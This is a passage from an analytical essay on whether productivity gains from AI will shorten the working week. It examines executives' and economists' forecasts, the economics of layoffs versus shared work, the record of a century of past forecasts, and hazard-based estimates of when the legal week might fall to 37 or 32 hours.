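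The table shows the growth in output per hour that these remarks would require, starting from a 40-hour week of eight-hour days. It treats "a few decades" as 30 years. The last column assumes that workers take a fifth of each gain as shorter hours, as they have in the past, and the rest as higher pay.

| Prediction | Weekly hours | Growth a year if workers take every gain as time | Growth a year if they take a fifth |
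|---|---|---|---|
| Four days in 30 years (Dimon) | 32 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Three and a half days in 30 years (Dimon) | 28 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Three days in 10 years (Gates) | 24 | 5.2% | 29% |
| Two days in 10 years (Gates) | 16 | 9.6% | 58% |

Dimon's four-day version is the only one that fits the historical record, since the fastest sustained growth in any world region has been about 4.4% a year. Gates's version would require either faster growth than any region has sustained or most people living on something other than wages.

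Gates has since become gloomier. He now emphasises the threat to jobs, and the short week has dropped out of the headlines. Pringle (2026) finds a "decidedly more cautious tone" in his August 2026 essay. He now doubts that retraining will be enough and suggests that governments reserve some jobs for people even where machines could do them, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). In September he warned of mass job loss unless the government acts, according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026).

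Executives have reasons to predict that AI will shorten the working week. A shorter week sounds better than layoffs to customers, staff and regulators, and a prediction about thirty years from now commits them to nothing today. Dimon could shorten the week at his own bank without waiting for Congress to act.

Schor (2025) has less at stake and a better argument. She accepts that productivity growth has rarely led to more free time in recent decades, but she thinks that if AI threatens a large share of jobs, the threat could be "a blessing in disguise". Sharing out the remaining work would then be a response to an emergency, as it was in the 1930s.

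### More work instead of less

Dan Schawbel, who runs a workplace research agency, favours shorter weeks but expects AI to leave hours unchanged. His best evidence is his 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, in which 45% thought they could finish their work in five hours a day if nobody interrupted them. Many still worked more than 40 hours a week. If people with three spare hours a day don't go home early, saving another half-hour with AI is unlikely to change that.

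He expects that when staff can write three reports in the time two used to take, their firm will ask for a fourth. Executives interviewed for *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave accounts that support this. Michael Manos, the technology chief at the data company Dun & Bradstreet, had cut eight hours of work to two and concluded that he could now get 20 hours' worth. Tim Walsh, who heads the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, expects to take on more business and more staff. Lichtenberg also cites a Berkeley study in which technology workers using AI felt more capable but busier and less able to switch off. The software company that doubled its output followed the same pattern.

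In Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, Schor points out that extra hours from salaried staff are "free" to the company. She once estimated that moving from hourly pay to a salary adds at least a hundred hours of work a year, or about two a week. In 2022, 44% of American employees were salaried.

Mark Dixon, head of the office-rental company IWG, told Schawbel that a shorter week would come "no time soon" because firms can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the cost on to customers. His company makes money when people go to offices, but the cost problem is real and contributed to the defeat of Spain's bill.

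Some of Schawbel's numbers are weaker. He reports, from research with the software company GoTo, that AI saves employees more than two hours a day, over four times what users reported in the American household survey. He also argues that a century of new technology, from electricity to the internet, took only four hours off the American week, from 38 in 1950 to 34 today. But most factories got electricity before 1950, in the same decades that the factory week fell to about 40 hours. He concludes that the four-day week is "a policy problem", which puts him closer to Sanders than to Dimon.

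### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that if AI put 40% of workers out of work and the rest kept their hours, the total amount of work would be the same as if everyone had a job and worked three days a week. He concludes that the difference between "catastrophe and wonderland" is a matter of distribution. He notes that American annual working hours have fallen about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a rise in unemployment. He suggests that governments could speed up the decline by declaring an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays.

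Baker reached a similar view in October 2026, in reply to Gates. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), he imagines 150 million Americans working 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours. If AI raised productivity by a third, he writes, they could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 each, which could mean a 30-hour week with 12 weeks off.

The arithmetic is wrong, but the argument still holds. Cutting total hours from 270 billion to 180 billion would take a 50% rise in productivity. A rise of a third would cut them to about 203 billion, or 1,350 per worker, which is close to what Germans work now and would allow a 30-hour week with seven weeks off. Getting there in a decade would require output per hour to grow by 2.9% a year, and reaching Baker's 180 billion would require 4.1%.

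Baker doesn't expect growth that fast. He cites the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts 1.5% a year over the next decade, or 16% in all. If workers took all of that gain as time off, a 40-hour week would fall to about 34.5 hours, and if they took a fifth of it, to 38.8.

Both economists are right that the total amount of work doesn't determine how many people have jobs. The historical comparison is less reassuring, because hours fell 40% over about 155 years, or 0.33% a year, which was slow enough for pay rises to cover the loss. If the week suddenly dropped to three days, everyone would lose 40% of their pay at the old hourly wage, and keeping weekly pay the same would take a 67% rise in hourly pay.

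### Why a firm usually prefers layoffs

These outcomes differ for an employer. Suppose an office has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour and cost another $300 a week in insurance, training and administration. AI then lets them do the same work in a fifth fewer hours, but the office has no extra customers.

| Choice | Staff | Weekly hours | Weekly pay each | Total weekly cost |
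|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | $1,200 | $150,000 |
| Lay off 20 people | 80 | 40 | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Share the work at the same hourly pay | 100 | 32 | $960 | $126,000 |
| Share the work at the same weekly pay | 100 | 32 | $1,200 | $150,000 |

Layoffs save the employer more than a shorter week does, even if staff accept a proportionate pay cut. A four-day week at full pay gives the whole saving to the workers, so the employer has no reason to choose it unless a union, a law or the fear of losing staff makes it worthwhile. American law leaves the choice to the employer. Baker (2018) notes that the United States is the only wealthy country where private firms can dismiss workers at will.

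Firms sometimes share work because dismissing people also costs money. In the example, keeping 20 extra people at the same hourly pay costs $6,000 a week, or $300 for each job saved. If recruiting and training a replacement costs $10,000, sharing the work is cheaper as long as the firm will need the person back within about 33 weeks. A recession might end that soon, but a productivity gain from AI would not reverse.

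### Short-time work

Governments can encourage shorter hours by paying part of the lost wages, as many European countries do in recessions. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, the employer pays for the hours people work, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% for parents. Someone who went from 40 hours to 32 would lose a fifth of their net pay, get back about three-fifths of that, and end up with roughly 92% of their old income.

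In 2009 German output fell by about 5%, but unemployment barely rose because firms cut hours and kept their staff. They did this partly through *Kurzarbeit*, the state-subsidised short-time work scheme, and partly by reducing overtime. In spring 2020 about six million workers were on the scheme. Hours then recovered with the economy, as did most of the hours lost to short-time working in the United States in the 1930s.

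The scheme is therefore good evidence that firms and workers can share work quickly when someone else pays, but poor evidence that it leads to a shorter standard week. German law requires the loss of work to be temporary. If a state supported jobs that AI had permanently shortened, it would have to keep paying, and some of the money would go to firms that would have kept their workers anyway. A subsidy that shrank each year as pay grew would make more sense, since ordinary raises could gradually take over the cost. This would resemble the long phase-ins of the German and Korean agreements.

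### Which jobs people could share

Some of the work that AI affects is easy to divide. Five people on 32 hours can answer as many customer calls or process as many claims as four people on 40. The work of a lawyer or a software engineer who carries a case or a system in their head is harder to divide, because each extra person has to learn it and then keep the others informed. Dividing work would also be harder if AI did the routine tasks of junior staff and left the judgement to senior staff, because the junior staff would have the spare hours and the senior staff the remaining work.

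The clearest employment change so far is a drop in hiring of young Americans for clerical and customer-service work, where jobs are easiest to share. The drop weakens the case for expecting pressure for shorter hours from inside the firm. Employees whose jobs are safe have little reason to give up pay for people the company never hired, and those people have no union there and no vote on the schedule.

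### Where the two sides part

Optimists and doubters disagree more about who would have the power to claim the time AI saves than about AI itself. Baker regards unions as the key institution and, in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), credits them with spreading the gains of 1947–73, when productivity grew by about 3% a year. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with about 6% today. But even with strong unions, the American week hardly shortened in 1947–73, because workers took the gains as pay and benefits. In most industries, a shorter week at full pay seems to require a strong union that makes hours its main demand, as IG Metall did in 1984.

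Workers can win shorter hours more easily when labour is scarce, because employers compete for them and can offer time off. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg that AI has so far only added jobs, and if that continued, the American pattern of 1914–19 would be the best guide. When jobs are scarce, workers lose that leverage. Schor's research found that how hard people work and how readily they strike depend on what losing a job would cost them, which is hard to reconcile with her hope that a threat to jobs will shorten the week. A slump can still cut hours through politics, as it almost did in 1933, when the Senate voted for a thirty-hour week, but such a cut depends on a majority that may not last.

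Finally, workers have to receive the gain before they can take it as time off. American pay is growing much more slowly than output per hour, and the Trump administration's tax break on overtime pay gives workers a reason to accept the extra hours that the 1938 law was meant to discourage. If most of the gain goes to shareholders, Schawbel's forecast follows without further assumptions about culture or management, because employees would have no raise to exchange for a Friday off.

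## Past forecasts and a worked timeline

People have been forecasting a much shorter working week for about a century, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the forecasts. Most were far too early. Some forecasters assumed that people would use productivity gains to work less, and others assumed that a recent fall in hours would continue at the same rate.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

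In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought people would by then work mainly to have something to do, and would share the remaining work by working fifteen hours a week. His forecast assumed no important wars, but the Second World War began in 1939.

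Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's forecast with British data up to 2011. Income per person was already 5.15 times its 1931 level, within the range Keynes predicted for 2030. But the average man's working year had fallen only from 2,500 hours to 1,840, and a fifteen-hour week would mean 780 hours a year.

Keynes's income forecast proved right partly because people worked longer hours than he predicted. If everyone in Britain in 2011 had cut their hours in the same proportion as a man going from 1,840 to 780 hours a year, income per person would have been only about 2.2 times the 1931 level (5.15 × 780/1,840).

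Keynes's main error was to overestimate the hours elasticity, which measures how much working hours fall as output per hour rises. Over those 80 years, British output per hour rose roughly sevenfold, ignoring changes in how many people had jobs, while men's hours fell by 26%. This implies an elasticity of about 0.16, in the middle of the range that economists find in longer records. His forecast that people would be four to eight times richer and work fifteen hours a week required an elasticity between 0.36 and 0.46.

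Keynes allowed that some wants, such as the wish to be better off than other people, have no limit, but he expected most needs to be met. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* points to new goods, such as cars and washing machines, that gave workers a reason to want more money. Jobs also became more pleasant. The economist Robert Gordon classes 47% of American jobs in 1910 as disagreeable, mostly farm, manual and domestic work, compared with 3% in 2009. If AI takes over the dull parts of office work, it could weaken demand for a shorter week in the same way.

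### The free time that came later in life

Crafts also counted hours over a whole lifetime, because men in 2011 could expect a much longer retirement. The table gives the estimates for a 20-year-old man. The last column is a reconstruction of what Keynes might have predicted, with a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy of 1961.

| Expected lifetime hours | 1931 | 2011 | Change | Keynes-style forecast for 2011 |
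|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | −25% | 35,233 |
| Leisure and housework | 169,152 | 267,959 | +58% | 258,720 |
| Leisure alone | 156,969 | 223,463 | +42% | 245,695 |

British men gained more lifetime hours outside paid work than Keynes would have expected, but partly because they lived longer. Paid work took 22.8% of a man's waking life in 2011, down from 38.5% in 1931 but still above the 12% in the Keynes-style forecast. Some of the time gained went into housework, which men did more of as their wives took jobs. The 1931 housework figure is an educated guess, and the estimates leave out women, whose paid work increased.

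About 69% of the extra time came in retirement. More than half of the rest came as holidays, which rose from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8. The think tank Avenir Suisse describes a similar shift in Switzerland, where a 20-year-old student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, half as much as someone born in 1930.

A long retirement may keep the working week long, because people have to pay for it. Crafts gives the example of a man with a pension of two-thirds of his final salary who goes half-time at 55. He loses five years' pay before he retires at 65, and then a third of a year's pay for each year of retirement. The total loss is about 8.8 years' salary at 1931 life expectancy and 11 years' at 2011 life expectancy.

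### American forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

After the Second World War, Americans made bolder forecasts with nearer dates. Angry Bear's *May Day* quotes two, both by labour economists, one of whom is unnamed. Newser's *When Did Americans Stop Dreaming of Leisure Time* quotes the Associated Press, and Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)* reprints a newspaper item about the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia.

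| Made in | Forecaster | For | Weekly hours forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Unnamed labour economist | 1990 | 20 | About 39 |
| 1950 | Associated Press | 2000 | 35 or even 20, fixed by law | Overtime threshold still 40 |
| 1961 | Clyde Dankert | 1980 | 30 | About 40 |
| 1967 | Sebastian de Grazia | 2000 | 31, perhaps 21 | About 36 |
| 1967 | Sebastian de Grazia | 2020 | 26, perhaps 16 | About 35 |

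The outcomes for 1980 and 1990 are the hours people reported to census-takers. Those for 2000 and 2020 are annual hours divided by 52, which gives a lower figure because the average includes holidays. Even by this lower measure, de Grazia's more cautious forecast for 2000 was five hours too low.

The 1949 forecast appears to be a straight-line extrapolation. The American factory week fell from 59.6 hours in 1899 to 39.2 in 1947. At that pace, it would have reached about 21 hours in 1990 and would reach zero around 2039. Most of the earlier fall came in two steps, so the average pace was a poor guide to the following decades.

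Other writers assumed that everyone would share the gains. Time's *The Futurists* predicted that machines would make all Americans in effect independently wealthy by 2000, and that even families without jobs would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. That income depended on government benefits that Congress never created.

Some famous forecasts from this period may never have been made. Writers often cite Senate testimony from 1967 that supposedly predicted Americans would soon have a 20-hour week or retire at 38, but Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, could not trace it. Veal did find that almost all writers of the time expected hours to keep falling, though many worried about what people would do with the free time.

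In his 1970 article "Less Leisure than You Think", the sceptic Gilbert Burck expected productivity to grow more slowly in some parts of the economy than in others. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) shows that extra income went to health care, which rose from 4.6% of American GDP in 1960 to 16.4% in 2011, and to college, whose cost rose fivefold after 1985. If AI makes software and reports cheap but not nursing or childcare, households will likewise need much of their extra pay for the services that stay expensive.

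### Two projections still open

In 2000 the economic historian Robert Fogel projected Americans' lifetime work to 2040, counting housework and commuting as well as paid work. Whaples gives the figures for a typical lifetime as 182,100 hours in 1880, 122,400 in 1995 and a projected 75,900 in 2040. Reaching the 2040 figure would require a fall of about 1.1% a year from 1995, three times the pace between 1880 and 1995. Annual hours per American worker have fallen by only 4% since 1990, so the projection now looks too optimistic unless people retire much earlier or do far less housework.

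The think tank Autonomy (2023) estimated that 8.8 million workers in Great Britain, 28% of the workforce, could have a 32-hour week at full pay by 2033 if the gains from large language models went into free time. In another scenario, 88% of workers could cut their hours by at least a tenth. These are estimates of what the technology would allow. Autonomy thought achieving the shorter hours would take concerted political action, according to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*.

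Britain is far from that path. If the 8.8 million workers were spread evenly across employers, about 390,000 employers would need a four-day week by 2033. Britain had 152 accredited four-day-week employers in early 2024, so the number would have to grow by about 140% a year for nine years. The recent growth rate was 32%. A few very large employers or a new law could close the gap faster, but we can't predict either from an estimate of what is technically possible.

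### What forecasters expect now

The best current forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, which it combines and scores. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) gave these forecasts for the United States on 5 December 2026. The ranges cover the middle half of the combined forecast, and the changes are relative to 2025.

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours | 38.0 (36.3 to 39.9) | 36.5 (31.6 to 38.8) |
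| Output per hour | +15% (8 to 26) | +28% (18 to 40) |
| Median hourly wage | +1.5% (−3 to +7) | +3% (−4 to +11) |

The average is now about 38 hours on this measure. Forecasters expect almost no change by 2030 and a fall of between one and two hours by 2035, but they see a one-in-four chance that the 2035 figure will be below 31.6 hours. In the first round, which Metaculus reported in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, they expected 34 hours by 2035, so they have become less confident of a large fall. Only 47 people had answered the 2035 question by December.

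The median forecasts of a 3% higher hourly wage and a 4% shorter week imply that weekly pay would fall about 1%, even though output per hour would rise by more than a quarter. The medians come from separate questions, so this calculation is rough, but the result looks more like an increase in part-time work than a shorter standard week or a four-day week at full pay. Some forecasters also expect on-the-job leisure, or "dark leisure", to keep reported hours above the hours people actually work.

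An older question, Metaculus' *How many hours will the average American employee work per week*, has a much lower estimate of 31.5 hours for 2030. It probably uses payroll figures, which include more part-time jobs. According to Trading Economics' *United States Average Weekly Hours* (2026), the payroll average was 34.3 hours in May 2026 and has stayed between 33.7 and 35.0 since 2006. A drop of nearly three hours in four years would be about twice that range. Either these forecasters have information the others lack, or few of them have updated their answers.

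All these questions concern average hours. Predictions about legal changes to the standard week are rare. Late in 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether Brazil would ban the six-day working week before 2026. Five people put the chance at 33%, and the ban didn't happen.

Economists have forecast growth but not weekly hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform all humans at many tasks and could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. AI has improved quickly since the survey, so 14% may be too low.

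In a working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the typical respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. If AI progress was rapid, the experts expected growth of about 4% a year, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Total work would drop a lot because fewer people would have jobs, but those who kept them could still work 40 hours a week.

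### How long earlier changes took

Forecasting a step in working hours is different from forecasting the average. One way to start is with how long earlier campaigns took. The table combines nineteenth-century, interwar and modern cases, with times counted from the first organised demand or proposal.

| Change | Started | Law or agreement | In place | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour day, British textile mills | 1830 | 1847 | 1853 | 23 |
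| Ten-hour day, Massachusetts mills | 1845 | 1874 | 1879 | 34 |
| Eight-hour day, US factories | 1865 | Various | 1919 | 54 |
| Eight-hour day, Danish industry | About 1890 | 1919 | 1920 | 30 |
| 40-hour week, US | 1922 | 1938 | 1940 | 18 |
| 35-hour week, German metalworkers | 1978 | 1984 | 1995 | 17 |
| 35-hour week, France | 1981 | 1998 | 2002 | 21 |
| 40-hour week, Japan | 1986 | 1987 | 1997 | 11 |
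| 40-hour week, Portugal | 1996 | 1996 | 1998 | 2 |
| 40-hour week, South Korea | 2000 | 2003 | 2011 | 11 |
| 40-hour week, Chile | 2017 | 2023 | 2028 (due) | 11 |

The median lag is 30 years for the five cases before 1945, 11 years for the six since 1978, and 18 years for all the cases. Counted from 2021, the year of the first 32-hour bill in the US Congress, those lags would put an American 32-hour week in 2051, 2032 or 2039, respectively.

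These dates assume that the campaign succeeds, and that being the first country to adopt a 32-hour week takes no longer than it took to adopt the 40-hour week after other countries had.

### Estimating an annual hazard

Another method allows for the possibility that no step happens. The forecaster picks a reference class of similar situations and divides the number of steps by the number of years in which one could have happened. This gives the annual hazard, *h*. The chance of at least one step within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

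The United States has had two general steps in about 150 years: the cut of 1914–19, which made the eight-hour day normal, and the cut of the 1930s, which led to the 40-hour week. Two divided by 150 gives a hazard of about 1.3% a year. A different reference class gives a different answer:

| Reference class | Steps | Years | Annual hazard | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
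| United States since 1876 | 2 | 150 | 1.3% | 13% | 28% |
| The campaigns above, plus two failures | 11 | 357 | 3.1% | 27% | 54% |
| National cuts since 1983 | 11 | 1,634 | 0.7% | 7% | 16% |
| National cuts to below 40 hours since 1983 | 3 | 1,634 | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

The second row counts only years in which a campaign was under way. The two failures are the American thirty-hour week, since 1932, and the German metalworkers' 32-hour week, since 1995. Without them the hazard would be 4.7%. Many other failed campaigns have been forgotten, so even 3.1% is probably too high.

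The last two rows use the eleven national reductions that Carry and colleagues list. The year totals include 43 years for each of the OECD's 38 members, and 38 is a rough guess at how many countries could have made such a cut. The list leaves out changes by collective agreement, such as Germany's, so the resulting estimates are probably too low.

A hazard of 4% a year would be reasonable for a country with a strong campaign already under way. It gives a 34% chance of a step within ten years and 64% within 25. It is hard to defend for the United States, which has had no step since 1940. With a constant 4% hazard, the chance of going 86 years without one would have been only 3%, compared with about 32% at 1.3%.

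With only two events, the usual 95% range for the American hazard would run from about 0.2% to 4.8% a year, assuming steps arrive at random at a constant rate. The choice between a hazard of 1% and one of 2% is therefore mostly a matter of judgement.

### Why steps cluster, and why that matters

The formula wrongly assumes that a step is equally likely every year. Both American steps fell in 1914–19 and 1930–35, about 12 of the 150 years. The yearly chance of a step was about 17% in those years and zero in the other 138.

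Wars make workers scarce and governments afraid of unrest, while slumps leave too little work to fill a long week. In the threshold model, both lower the cost of switching to a shorter week.

Clustering also reduces the independent evidence. Much of Europe adopted the eight-hour day between 1917 and 1920, but those countries were copying one another and responding to the same war. Treating them as a dozen separate cases would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

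A forecaster can instead estimate how likely a crisis is, and how likely a crisis is to shorten the week. Since 1876 the United States has had about six large shocks: the depression of the 1890s, two world wars, the Great Depression, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic. Two of them produced a step. With one shock every 25 years on average and a one-in-three chance each time, the probability of a step within 25 years is again about 28%. But that figure averages over futures with and without a crisis, and the chance is close to zero unless a crisis begins, when it rises to about a third.

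A forecast for the United States depends partly on whether AI causes a crisis. Economists in the survey mostly don't expect one. Even with very rapid AI progress, they forecast unemployment of about 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is lower than in the years after 2008, when the standard week did not change.

Small cuts to the working week cluster less around wars and depressions. Portugal and South Korea each cut the legal week by four hours in ordinary times, mainly to catch up with other countries. The clustering is most serious as a forecasting problem for a cut to 32 hours, which would be as large as the cuts that needed a war or a depression.

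### A worked illustration

The following calculation combines the hazard with productivity growth. Its numbers are assumptions that a reader can replace.

1. Start with the American hazard of 1.33% a year for a small step, here a cut from 40 hours to 37.
2. Multiply by the growth rate of output per hour divided by 2%, which is roughly the American average since 1947. In the threshold model, twice the growth halves the wait.
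3. Double the hazard where unions and employers bargain for whole industries, and halve it where they don't. West Germany went from 48 hours to 40 and then to 35, two large cuts in the 76 years since 1950, or 2.6% a year. The United States has had none in that time.
4. For a step to 32 hours, divide the hazard by four, because only three of the eleven national cuts since 1983 went below 40 hours. This is generous, since none of them went below 35.
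5. Count only the years after output per hour has grown enough to pay for the cut. That takes a rise of 8% for 37 hours and 25% for 32 hours.

The slow scenario has output per hour growing by 1.5% a year, the Congressional Budget Office's forecast. The middle scenario is 3%, roughly the American pace of the late 1990s. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives some reason to think this is possible. It extrapolates from experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, and estimates that language models could raise productivity by about 20% over ten years. That would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, assuming the mix of tasks in the economy doesn't change. The very fast scenario is 6% a year, about twice the American pace of 1947–73.

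| Growth in output per hour | Industry-wide bargaining | 37 hours within 10 years | 37 hours within 25 years | 32 hours within 10 years | 32 hours within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | Strong | 9% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| 1.5% a year | Weak | 2% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| 3% a year | Strong | 26% | 60% | 2% | 16% |
| 3% a year | Weak | 7% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 6% a year | Strong | 51% | 86% | 12% | 35% |
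| 6% a year | Weak | 16% | 38% | 3% | 10% |

For example, in the middle scenario, the hazard for a small step in a country with strong bargaining is 1.33% × 1.5 × 2 = 4% a year. At 3% growth, it takes about 2.6 years to make up for the output lost by moving to a 37-hour week. That leaves 7.4 of the first ten years in which the step could happen, so the chance of the step within ten years is 1 − 0.96^7.4, or about 26%.

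The illustration gives the bargaining system the same weight as a fourfold difference in productivity growth. The German and American records support a large effect from bargaining, but two countries can't establish its exact size. The results also depend on the starting hazard. With 3% growth and weak bargaining, halving that hazard would cut the 25-year chance of a small step from 20% to 11%, and doubling it would raise the chance to 36%.

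The table also assumes that pay grows as fast as output per hour, which isn't happening in the United States. At the latest rate of 0.7% a year, pay would take 11 years to grow enough to cover a 37-hour week and 32 years to cover a 32-hour week. If we use that rate instead of productivity growth, the chance of a small step within 25 years is about 3% in a country with weak bargaining, and there is no chance of a 32-hour week at full pay in that time.

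That zero is too strict, because a government could impose a shorter week before pay had caught up, as France did with the help of tax cuts, or a crisis could bring a shorter week with less pay. The illustration leaves out both possibilities, so its figures for 32 hours are more likely to be too low than its figures for 37.

### What should change the forecast

Karger and colleagues found that experts in the economists' survey disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. New AI models are therefore weaker evidence about the working week than data on pay, output and bargaining. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen so that ordinary year-to-year variation wouldn't usually cross them.

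| What to watch | Latest figure | Threshold | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Up 2.4% in a year | 3% a year for three years | Use the 3% rows |
| US real hourly pay | Up 0.7% in a year | 2% a year for three years | Assume that pay can cover a shorter week |
| US work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Above 3.8% by mid-2028 | Give more weight to the 3% and 6% rows |
| US payroll week | 34.3 hours | Below 33.7 without a recession | Raise the US hazard by half |
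| Industry agreements | 35 hours for German metalworkers | 32 hours at full pay for 100,000 workers | Double the hazard for 32 hours where bargaining is strong |
| National laws | None below 35 hours | One country goes lower | Double the hazard for 32 hours everywhere |
| US 32-hour bill | In committee | Passes either chamber | Double the US hazard for two years |
| Accredited four-day employers in the UK | 152 in 2024 | 14,000 before 2035 | Double the UK hazard |
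| US unemployment | – | Above 8% for a year | Use the one-in-three chance for a crisis |

The threshold for time savings comes from the American survey series. If the share of hours saved kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 3.8% by mid-2028. If it rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 3.2%. A share below 3.2% would be a reason to favour the 1.5% rows.

The payroll week needs the most careful interpretation. A recession brought it to its low of 33.7 hours in June 2009, and it can also fall when more people take part-time jobs. A fall in the factory week, which was 40.4 hours in May 2026 including 3.1 hours of overtime, would be better evidence that full-time schedules were changing. The bill's threshold is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a thirty-hour bill passed the Senate in 1933 and went no further. The threshold's effect therefore expires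 after two years.

Germany may loosen its eight-hour day, and South Korea may exempt AI and chip projects from its 52-hour cap. If either change went through and other countries followed, the hazard for strong-bargaining countries should probably fall by about a third, because governments would be treating AI as a reason for longer hours.

Later evidence could also show that the illustration is wrong. In the 3% scenario, each country with strong bargaining has a 26% chance of taking a small step within ten years. If ten such countries had that growth and their outcomes were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them shortened its week by the end of 2036. Their outcomes aren't independent, so seeing no change would be weaker evidence than the 5% suggests, but it would still be a good reason to halve the starting hazard.
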